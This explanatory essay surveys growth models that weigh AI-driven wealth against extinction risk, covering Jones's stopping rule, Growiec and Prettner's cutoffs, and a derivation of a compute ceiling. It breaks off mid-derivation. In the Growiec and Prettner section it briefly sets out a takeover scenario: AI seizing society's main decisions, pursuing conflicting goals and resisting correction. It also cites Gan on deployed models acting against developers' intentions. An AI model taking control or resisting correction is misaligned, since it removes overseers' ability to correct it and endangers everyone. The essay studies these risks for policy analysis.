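# Economic growth models with catastrophe hazards and the case for a ceiling on AI training compute

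## What are a catastrophe hazard, a steady state and a compute ceiling?

Economic growth models describe how technology and resources raise a society's living standards over time. A small group of these models includes the risk that the technology that makes people richer also causes a disaster from which nobody recovers. AI developers get more capable systems largely by using more computation to train them. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. If more computation brings both growth and danger, the policy question is whether to stop increasing it permanently at some level.

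### How danger adds up

The catastrophe hazard is the chance per unit of time that an irreversible catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it is 1 percent a year. The chance of getting through one year is then 0.99, through two years 0.99 × 0.99, and through forty years 0.99 multiplied by itself forty times, which is about 0.67. If the danger runs continuously and not in yearly lumps, the probability of surviving T years at a constant hazard δ is

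S(T) = e^(−δT)

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses this survival formula to weigh growth from AI against human extinction. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving forty years is e^(−0.4), again about 0.67, so the chance of catastrophe is about 33 percent. Adding up the yearly risks gives 40 percent, which is too high because it counts the risk in later years even in worlds where the catastrophe has already happened.

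That naive sum is still useful. It is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When the hazard varies over time, H is the area under its curve. Unlike probabilities, cumulative hazards can be added together. When H is small, it nearly equals the probability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models how a regulator might slow an AI laboratory, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, which makes H 0.12 and the probability about 11 percent. The gap widens as H grows, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

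Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that survival over an unlimited future is possible only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. With a constant hazard, however small, the area is infinite. At one in ten thousand a year, H reaches 1 after ten thousand years, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, and the chance keeps rising after that. A hazard that starts a hundred times higher, at 1 percent a year, but halves every decade adds up to only 0.14 over all time, or a chance of about 13 percent. Whether the hazard falls, and how fast, can therefore matter more than its level today.

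### State hazard and step hazard

A state hazard accrues for as long as a technology of a given level is in use. It is like the risk to a family living on a flood plain, where each further year adds to the chance that they will be flooded, even if they change nothing. A step hazard accrues each time the technology advances, however long the advance takes. An operation under general anaesthetic carries this kind of risk, since the danger comes with the operation and a year's delay does not by itself make it larger or smaller. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and gives asteroid impact as a typical state hazard and AI as perhaps the clearest step hazard. Some authors call step hazard "transition risk".

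AI plausibly carries both. According to Gan, a deployed model can act against its developers' intentions, and every month in use gives it more chances to do so. Training a stronger model is also dangerous, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties.

The speed of technical progress affects the cumulative state hazard but not the cumulative step hazard. For example, if a stretch of progress takes ten years, with a state hazard of 1 percent a year and a step hazard that totals 0.10, each contributes 0.10 to the cumulative hazard. If the same progress takes five years, the state part falls to 0.05 and the step part stays at 0.10. If it takes twenty years, the state part rises to 0.20. A halt stops the step hazard at once, but whatever already exists continues to add state hazard.

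In the simplest version of Jones's model, the hazard is economically a step hazard, although Jones states it as a rate per year of running the AI, which makes it look like a state hazard. The danger ends when society stops using AI to grow, and the survivors keep their higher consumption forever in perfect safety. With growth of 10 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent, the cumulative hazard therefore depends only on how far consumption rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the general complaint that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe.

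### Weighing wealth against survival

To decide whether a hazard is worth accepting, economists imagine a social planner, a single decision maker who maximises everyone's expected wellbeing. This lets them ask what would be best without also asking who could bring it about.

The planner needs a discount rate, ρ, which sets how much less a future year counts than the present one. Wellbeing a century from now counts 37 percent as much as wellbeing today if the rate is 1 percent a year, and about 14 percent as much if it is 2 percent. A constant flow of wellbeing u that lasts forever has a value of u/ρ, which at 1 percent equals a hundred years of the flow without discounting. A constant catastrophe hazard δ has the same effect as adding δ to the discount rate, because future wellbeing counts only if the catastrophe hasn't happened by then. The value therefore falls to u/(ρ + δ), so a permanent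 hazard of 1 percent a year halves the value of the future for a planner who discounts at 1 percent.

Next comes the curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones uses the standard form in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person and ū is a constant. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so ū must be large enough to make the utility of being alive positive. With γ equal to 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. With γ equal to 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total gain from all future doublings is finite and utility cannot rise above ū.

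How much a planner would pay to avoid death follows from the same function. Write u′(c) for marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Dividing the utility of a year of life, u(c), by u′(c) turns it into money, and dividing again by c expresses it in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

This is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones estimates its present size from the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones divides $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year. Dividing that by American consumption per person, which was around $40,000 a year, gives 6.25, which Jones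 rounds to 6.

The same division yields about 5.9 with figures for 2024, little changed from the earlier result. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $13.7 million for that year, and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Per Capita Personal Consumption Expenditures* series gives $58,499.

A value of 6 means that a 1 percent hazard for one year is as bad for each person as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, counting only that year of life. The calibration cannot determine how the number changes as people get richer, which depends almost entirely on γ. The figures below follow from Jones's formulas, with today's consumption set to 1 and v(1) set to 6 in both cases.

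| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | v(c), γ = 1 | v(c), γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 13 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 69 |
| without limit | no bound | 7.0 | no bound | no bound |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth would raise utility by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. People disagree about how much extinction risk faster growth could justify largely because they disagree about which utility column is right.

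The models also apply v beyond the evidence for it. That evidence shows what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves, but the planner uses the same value for human extinction, and so treats the death of a tenth of the population as no worse than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people reject this equivalence, and that dropping it could make the planner more cautious.

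### Steady states

An economic model is in a steady state when its quantities stay constant indefinitely, even though activity continues. For example, the water level in a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open settles once inflow matches outflow. In Jones's example, a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed span. The population settles at annual births multiplied by lifespan, so doubling the lifespan doubles the steady-state population.

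For AI, the relevant steady state is one in which compute stops rising and the hazard settles at a constant value. This state is not necessarily safe, because any constant hazard above zero makes the probability of surviving forever zero, as shown above. A planner who discounts the future may still prefer it, since its value, u/(ρ + δ), may exceed that of the alternatives. A pause differs from a steady state because it is temporary.

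Holding training compute fixed would not by itself produce a steady state either, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of the same computation. Economists of AI combine the two factors in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models on one scale of capability, suggest that algorithmic progress would add about 0.3 units a year on that scale if training compute stayed constant. A steady state would also require that progress to stop or be offset by something else.

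### Training compute as a handle on capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, one chip would need roughly ten thousand years to reach 10^26 operations, a figure that appears in regulation. Developers use tens of thousands of chips at once.

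Regulators use training compute because it tracks capability and is easy to count. Researchers have repeatedly found "scaling laws", regular relations between the compute used in training and a model's prediction error. Training compute is also linked to useful skills, though more loosely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase brings about the same improvement. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve that flattens at high compute. The two findings can both be true, because the second concerns scores on individual benchmarks, and a benchmark has a maximum score however capable the model is.

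Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and that an outsider can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to evade a limit also ends up with a weaker model, if the algorithms stay the same. Which compute to count is less settled. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run and leave out later fine-tuning, although they report that such later enhancements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute.

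Compute's link to danger is even less direct. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is tight. They conclude that compute should serve as a first filter for closer scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) states more bluntly that compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. A ceiling would define such conditions, so anyone who favours one has to explain why a crude measure is good enough.

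### Four limits that people confuse

A compute ceiling is a fixed maximum on the training compute of any one model, measured in FLOP. The policy essay *Keep the Future Human* works through an example with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. A ceiling differs from the thresholds already in law because no developer may exceed it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows developers to train models with more than 10^25 operations if they meet duties such as testing and incident reporting.

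Unlike a ceiling, a limit on the yearly growth of compute delays each level of compute without ruling any out. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. If a rule cut growth from fivefold to twofold a year, a thousandfold increase would take about ten years instead of a little over four.

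A research-share cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to improving AI, leaving the rest for uses such as serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15 percent and count experiments and data generation as capabilities work, along with training. Their cap is therefore broader than a compute ceiling, which doesn't limit how many small experiments a laboratory runs. It is also weaker in one respect, because the amount of compute it allows grows with the developer's total. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative accounts, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research. If its total compute quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, a 15 percent share will equal the original amount of capabilities compute after about thirteen months. The cap also doesn't stop the company from using its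 whole allowance to train one very large model.

A hazard ceiling limits the estimated catastrophe hazard directly, not through proxies, however much compute is used. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, gives the example of 1 percent a month per company, as estimated by outside assessors. Gan contrasts this with the research-share approach, in which rules on how a laboratory divides its compute fix the dates of progress but not the level of danger. A hazard ceiling fixes the danger instead, so progress may come later. The main weakness is that nobody can measure the hazard directly. A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk over time. A company that stayed at 1 percent a month for five years would accumulate a hazard of 0.6, which is a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

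Any of these limits can be fixed or conditional. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes rules that always apply from rules that apply only while some test is met or failed. A ban on training runs above 10^27 operations until assessors accept the safety evidence is a conditional compute ceiling. A fixed ceiling would stay in force even if researchers learned to make larger models safe.

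## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

A planner has a reason to stop at some level of AI only if the next step of growth is eventually worth less than the risk it brings. In *The AI Dilemma*, the journal version of the 2023 paper, Jones (2024) uses two small models to work out when that happens. In one, the planner chooses how long to run a dangerous AI, and in the other, the planner makes a single, permanent decision about whether to adopt it.

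### A rule for when to stop

Suppose that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and that it carries a catastrophe hazard δ for as long as society uses it to grow. After T years of use, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Survivors consume that amount forever. With N people and a discount rate ρ, expected welfare is

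W(T) = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Using the AI for slightly longer does two things. It lowers the chance of survival at the rate δ, which costs δu(c) per person. It also raises consumption by gc, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), so the gain is gcu′(c). The planner continues while the gain exceeds the cost and stops when they are equal. Dividing both by δu′(c)c gives the stopping rule

v(c*) = g/δ

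where c* is the consumption at which the planner stops and v is the value of a year of life, in years of consumption. N and ρ have cancelled out. The people who gain from growth are the same people who stand to die, and both effects last forever, so a planner who cares a great deal about the distant future stops exactly where an impatient one does.

In the United States v is now about 6. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, their ratio is 10, and growth is worth the danger until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ. When γ is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. The logarithm has to go up by 4, which means multiplying consumption by e⁴, or about 55. When γ is 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1 with today's consumption set to 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher. Jones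 gets these results for a hazard of 1 percent a year:

| γ | Consumption at the stop (today = 1) | Years of use, T* | Total probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. The planner with γ = 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a gain three times as large.

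At a hazard of 2 percent a year, the ratio is 5, already below 6, so the planner never starts, whichever γ applies. The cutoff is a hazard of 10 percent divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Jones calls the two hazard values "completely made up", and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell 1 percent from 2. Yet a planner with γ at 1 would choose forty years of explosive growth at a hazard of 1 percent and none at 2 percent.

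T* in effect limits how much society uses AI. Inside the model, the limit is permanent as long as the hazard stays the same, because v never falls as people get richer and a planner who has reached the limit has no reason to resume. If the hazard changes, so does the limit. Suppose γ is 2 and the hazard drops from 1 percent to 0.5 percent after the planner has stopped. The ratio becomes 20, and the planner starts again and continues until consumption is three times today's.

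Under this rule, with γ at 1, the cumulative hazard that the planner accepts is 1 − 6δ/g, so a smaller yearly hazard leads to a larger total risk. At 0.1 percent a year, the planner runs the AI for 940 years and accepts a 61 percent chance of catastrophe. More curvature sharply limits the risk the planner accepts. With γ at 2, the total chance of catastrophe never goes above about 5.4 percent, whatever the yearly hazard.

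People at different incomes would also stop at different points. With γ at 2, someone who lives on half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept AI-driven growth for about five years, even at the 2 percent hazard that an average American would refuse. Jones concludes more generally that poorer people have more reason to take the gamble.

The assumed growth rate is as questionable as the hazard. American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, and Jones chose 10 percent to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones is more cautious about timing. Production depends on "weak links", tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold back everything else, so automating most of an economy may raise growth only a little at first. Weak links may also bring the risks sooner, since an attacker with a powerful AI needs to break only one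 of them. In slides for the same essay, Jones expects that growth could explode, "but slowly", and Princeton's summary of a talk on the underlying model mentions a delay of 75 years. If growth with AI is 3 percent a year in the meantime, the planner refuses to start at a hazard of 0.5 percent, down from 1.7 percent.

### A single gamble

The second model solves for the largest one-time risk the planner would accept, so it doesn't require a guess at the hazard. Adopting AI now kills everyone immediately with probability p. If people survive, consumption grows faster permanently, and they may also live longer.

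Let b be the birth rate and m the yearly death rate. Population grows at b − m, which offsets part of the discount rate and leaves an effective rate r = ρ − b + m. Adding up everyone's discounted utility, with γ above 1 and with today's consumption and population both set to 1, gives

U(g, m) = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

The first term is what the future would be worth if consumption were infinite from the start. The second is what people lose because it isn't. The planner adopts AI if (1 − p) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it, so the highest acceptable risk is

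p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

Jones assumes growth of 2 percent without AI and 10 percent with it, a death rate of 1 percent, and a value of 1 percent for ρ − b, which makes r 2 percent. With γ at 2, ū is 7 and the first term is 350. Without AI, the second term is 25, so the future is worth 325. Growth of 10 percent shrinks the second term to 8.3 and raises the total to 341.7, a gain of about a twentieth, so the planner accepts a risk of at most 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption, which would eliminate the second term, would raise that cutoff to only 7.1 percent.

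| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, so the planner accepts any risk of extinction short of certainty to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

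### Why longer lives change the answer

The right half of the table assumes that AI also cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. Almost all of the increase comes from the extra years of life. If people lived twice as long but growth stayed at 2 percent, the acceptable risk would still be 25.8 percent.

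Extra consumption can raise utility only up to its upper bound, whereas an extra year of life adds a full year's utility however rich people already are. A summary by Markus' Academy, the Princeton lecture series where Jones presented the model in 2023, describes the trade-off as "lives vs lives" rather than lives against consumption.

A lower discount rate reduces the acceptable extinction risk if AI brings infinite consumption but no extra years of life, and raises it if AI lengthens lives. Without longer lives, extinction destroys more value when the future gets more weight, while the gain from AI stays bounded. With γ at 2, lowering ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as the effective discount rate r does. With longer lives, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to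 91 percent. The effective rate is then 0.05 percent with AI and 0.55 percent without it, so the future with AI is worth over ten times as much.

Despite an apparent concern for future generations, a planner this patient would gamble them all at odds of one in ten because of how the planner counts people. If births continue at the same rate and deaths halve, population grows half a percentage point faster forever. Jones answers that the result doesn't require permanent population growth. With a fixed number of births a year, doubling lifespans only doubles the steady-state population, and a planner who doesn't discount still accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. But this result depends on adding up everyone's utility, so that twice as many people are worth twice as much.

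Raising the birth rate by half a percentage point changes r exactly as much as lowering the death rate by half a point. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, each additional half point of population growth adds about 23 percentage points to the acceptable risk, raising it from 7 percent to 30, 54 and then 77 percent. An AI that led to a baby boom, or to large numbers of digital minds that the planner counted as people, could therefore justify nearly any extinction risk.

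A planner might instead value each additional person less than the last, as γ above 1 already assumes for additional consumption. Suppose the planner values the logarithm of the number of people alive and still assigns extinction a value of zero. Doubling the population from eight billion raises the logarithm from 22.8 to 23.5, so the acceptable risk in the example of doubled lifespans drops from 50 percent to 3 percent. The exact figure means little because it depends on the unit, and counting people in millions would give 7 percent. Either way, the planner accepts far less risk when a second eight billion people are worth less than the first. A cutoff for a single gamble is also a poor guide to a series of them, since five gambles with a 29 percent risk of extinction each would leave humanity an 18 percent chance of survival.

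Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes another case for longer lives that counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

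The 97 percent figure is the risk at which expected years of life break even, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. If medicine added only 20 years, the same formula would give 33 percent. If people discount future years of their own lives at 3 percent, even a 1,400-year life justifies a risk of only about 44 percent. These numbers are still high enough that anyone who thinks only existing people matter has to take them seriously. For anyone who also values future people, the calculation leaves out most of what extinction would destroy.

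### A much lower cutoff

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses similar economics but finds that a much lower extinction risk is acceptable. In its baseline, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent. Under these assumptions, the planner rejects any immediate extinction risk above 0.28 percent.

They start from a tree of scenarios. AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions in society with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human wellbeing with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that it resists correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong. The total probability of catastrophe is

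p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

which comes to 19 percent if each of the four is 50 percent. Without a takeover, they assume, slow human decisions hold the economy back, and in their calculations growth stays at 1.75 percent with no danger from AI. Explosive growth under human control is therefore not on the menu. A reader who thinks it possible will find the choice too stark.

After a takeover, people can die out in several ways. The AI may not care about them at all, which kills them at once. It may pursue too narrow a version of human welfare and neglect something vital, such as fresh water, or too wide a version and produce something lethal. It may stop working once people cannot live without it. Or the side effects of rapid growth may build up, and for that case Growiec and Prettner use two hazard functions, where C is consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum:

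h(t) = ε log C(t)

h(t) = h̄(1 − e^(−ζ(C(t) − 1)))

Under the first, the hazard rises linearly without limit when consumption grows exponentially. Under the second, it levels off at h̄. Both are state hazards, and neither returns to zero, so extinction is eventually certain. If consumption starts at subsistence, expected survival time under the first is √(π/(2εg)) years, or about 230 years with growth of 30 percent and ε at 0.0001.

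For each scenario they compute discounted utility with and without a takeover and look for the level of danger that makes the two equal. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, they find:

| What the planner will accept | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Earliest date for certain extinction | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
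| Highest yearly hazard, if it levels off | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |
| Highest ε, if the hazard keeps rising | 0.0009 | about 0 | about 0 |

The planner accepts somewhat more extinction risk if extinction would come later. With γ at 1.5, the planner accepts a 1.2 percent chance that an AI that is almost certainly safe at the takeover will cause extinction fifty years later, because discounting at 3 percent reduces anything that happens after fifty years to less than a quarter of its value.

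Even with γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption forever to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also supports spending more, but his figure is lower, at least 1 percent of output a year in most scenarios.

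The gap between 0.28 percent and the cutoffs in Jones's second model matters for real decisions because it changes whether the risks people have estimated for AI would be acceptable. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put AI's contribution to the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 3 percentage points, and that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the extinction risk from AI at about 10 percent. Both exceed the 0.28 percent cutoff. With γ at 2, a cutoff of 4.9 percent would make the first risk acceptable but not the second. With a cutoff of 29 percent, both would be acceptable.

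Most of the gap comes from the value assigned to a year of life, and hardly any from assumptions about AI. The cutoffs that Growiec and Prettner report for γ = 1 imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which utility is zero. Measuring consumption in dollars and setting utility to zero at one dollar a year would give that ratio. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the 6 that Jones takes from observed behaviour. Using 6 in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. With γ = 2, the same change raises it from 0.001 percent to about 8 percent.

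The 0.28 percent figure does not follow from ordinary attitudes to risk, although the paper suggests it does by calling γ = 1.5 realistic. A planner could still defend roughly that number by claiming that extinction is some seventy times worse than the deaths of everyone alive added together, but the paper doesn't argue for this moral claim.

### Where utility reaches zero

Jones's calibration has a problem at low incomes. The choice of zero for the utility of death is arbitrary and harmless, but once v is set to 6 for an average American, γ also determines how poor a person must be before the model counts life as no better than death. The figures below follow from Jones's formulas, with American consumption per person at its 2024 level of about $58,500.

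| γ | Consumption at which life is worth no more than death | Acceptable one-time risk for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $145 a year | 36% |
| 1.2 | $1,100 a year | 20% |
| 1.5 | $3,700 a year | 10% |
| 2 | $8,400 a year | 5% |
| 3 | $16,200 a year | 2% |

Jones notes that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries, which would put people there at under $1,200 a year. With γ = 2, a planner would count their lives, and those of most Americans in 1870, as worse than death. The highest γ that avoids this is about 1.2, which gives a cutoff of 20 percent, four times the figure for γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by setting the income at which life is no better than death near the bottom of the income scale, but this gives them the implausible 430.

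A single constant γ has to describe utility at every income, from destitution to unlimited wealth. A curve that bent more sharply at high incomes could imply that the poor have lives worth living, keep v at 6 today and still be bounded. But the answer would then depend on how utility behaves at incomes nobody has ever had, and the evidence for γ above 1 comes from individuals at ordinary incomes. Growiec and Prettner concede that γ also has to describe how people spread consumption over time, and that its bearing on human extinction is "uncharted territory". I still think bounded utility is the better assumption, if only because a planner with unbounded utility would accept near-certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. The models don't determine how tight the bound is.

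### Ten percent of people, or a ten percent chance of everyone

Jones's equivalence between the death of a tenth of the population and a 10 percent chance of extinction holds for a selfish person, but Growiec and Prettner (2025) show in *The Paradox of Doom* that it no longer holds when people care about their descendants. Let m be the yearly chance that an individual dies and M the yearly chance of extinction. A selfish person weights utility t years ahead by (1 − m)^t (1 − M)^t, so m and M have the same effect. For a family line whose births exactly replace its deaths, the weight is (1 − M)^t. Individual mortality drops out because children replace the dead, while the extinction risk remains because extinction leaves no one to replace them.

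Giving extinction extra weight can overturn the results. If the planner in Jones's first model counts extinction as twice as bad as everyone's separate deaths, the effect is the same as doubling v from 6 to 12. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the ratio of growth to hazard is 10, which is then too low to justify running the AI. The planner with γ = 1, who would have run it for forty years, never switches it on.

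Public spending on asteroid defence implies a much lower value of life than the $10 million in Jones's calibration. According to Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, Judy Chevalier used that spending to infer a value of about $750,000 per life. If this were society's considered judgement, v would be below 1 and the planner would tolerate enormous hazards. But the low figure may equally show that governments neglect dangers that have not materialised in living memory.

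Growiec and Prettner offer a further reason for low spending. A higher chance of extinction makes future benefits less likely to arrive, so people who believe the chance is higher discount the future more and have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. In the simplest case, with constant welfare u, discount rate ρ and extinction risk M, the value of the future is u/(ρ + M), and a small cut in M is worth u/(ρ + M)² per unit. If ρ is 1 percent, the same small cut is worth about three times as much when M is 0.1 percent a year as when it is 1 percent. A pessimist therefore has less reason to make a small improvement, but still has a strong reason to remove the danger altogether.

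Besides treating stagnation as safe, Jones's models assume that the risk from AI cannot be reduced, a limitation Jones acknowledges. Investment in safety might lower the risk, in which case it may be best to wait until no further reduction is possible before applying the cutoffs. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding such a pause. If growth were the only benefit, a planner with γ at 2 would reject AI that carried a 10 percent risk today but accept the same AI once research had brought the risk below 4.9 percent.

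## At what level of compute would a planner stop for good?

In Jones's first model, the danger from AI ends as soon as society stops using it to grow. If powerful models stay dangerous for as long as people run them, the planner also has to choose how much danger to accept after stopping. Environmental economists have studied similar choices about waste and fisheries since the 1970s, and Gan builds on their models to study the regulation of AI laboratories.

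### Waste, fish and the discount rate

*Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) models a society that consumes nuclear energy and accumulates radioactive waste. The waste is harmless until it passes a critical level, when wellbeing drops to zero. The critical level varies at random, so a larger stock of waste means a higher chance of disaster at every moment. Society can recover if the stock falls again. In a second model, society consumes a resource without knowing how much of it exists, and running out is a permanent catastrophe. The probability that the resource hasn't yet run out acts like an extra discount rate, and society may consume the resource faster than it would if it knew the size of the stock.

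As explained earlier, a constant catastrophe hazard adds to the discount rate. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) compares this to a person becoming less patient as their risk of dying rises. The owner of a forest that might burn down has a similar reason to fell the trees early.

If restraint also lowers the hazard, the planner has a reason to hold back as well as a reason to hurry. A fishery shows how the two reasons compete. Let s be the stock of fish, G(s) its natural growth per year and r the discount rate. Without any hazard, the best stock satisfies G′(s) = r, which means that one more fish left in the sea adds as much to the stock each year as its price would earn in interest. If the whole stock may collapse at a constant hazard λ, the condition becomes

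G′(s) = r + λ

Suppose that G(s) = s(1 − s), with the largest possible stock set to 1, and that r is 5 percent. The best stock is then 0.475, and a constant hazard of 5 percent lowers it to 0.45. The threat of collapse makes the planner fish harder. When the hazard depends on the stock, there is one more term:

G′(s) = r + λ(s) + λ′(s)G(s)/(r + λ(s))

The new term is negative because λ falls as the stock grows, and it pushes the planner towards leaving more fish in the sea. With the same numbers, the planner is more cautious with the hazard than without it if 1 percent more fish cuts the hazard by more than about 0.19 percent.

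The results change if the fish survive the disaster but reproduce more slowly afterwards. A fish left in the sea then keeps its value, so a constant hazard has no effect on the best stock, and a hazard that is lower when the stock is larger always leads to more caution. Human extinction leaves nothing of value behind, so it resembles a collapse of the stock, where the hazard can lead to more caution or less. An AI disaster that permanently slowed progress but left people alive would be closer to the case where the fish survive.

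Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, studied an irreversible collapse whose risk never falls as pollution rises. De Zeeuw and Zemel (2012), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, report that in models of such "doomsday" events, the planner pollutes more when the hazard is constant, and may pollute more or less when the hazard rises with pollution. The planner pollutes less only if the proportional rise in the hazard from one more unit of pollution exceeds the marginal benefit of emissions divided by the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy.

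*The management of fragile resources* (Tsur and Zemel, 2015) gives a numerical example in which a catastrophe permanently cuts income to 5 percent of its former level. Each unit of pollution adds one percentage point to the yearly hazard, and pollution can reach at most 20 units. The planner settles at 9.44 units and accepts a hazard of 9.4 percent a year, because keeping pollution that low already takes more than half of society's income. If the hazard were constant, the planner would let pollution rise to 20 units, however large the hazard or the loss.

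A constant hazard makes a planner impatient, and an impatient planner invests less. In a fishery, where restraint is a form of investment, that means catching more fish now. Expanding compute is itself an investment, so the same impatience would lead the planner to build fewer data centres. But a hazard gives the planner a safety reason to cap compute only if the hazard rises with compute.

### Choosing a danger to live with

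The same method can produce a compute ceiling. The calculation that follows is an illustration with assumed numbers, not an estimate.

Let K be the training compute of the largest model in use, with today's level set to 1, and suppose that consumption per person is proportional to K^a. If a is 0.1, ten times as much compute makes people 26 percent richer. Algorithms and the rest of the economy stay as they are, and the planner can raise or lower K at no cost. The hazard h(K) is a state hazard. If the planner holds K forever, expected welfare per person is

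W(K) = u(c(K))/(ρ + h(K))

which is Tsur and Zemel's expression for the value of a steady state, adapted to compute.

Raising K by 1 percent raises consumption by a percent. Since v(c) is u(c)/(u′(c)c), this raises utility by a/v(c) percent. It also raises the hazard by η percent, where η is the hazard elasticity, and so reduces the value of the future by ηh/(ρ + h) percent. At the ceiling, the gain and the loss are equal:

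a/v(c) = η × h/(ρ + h)

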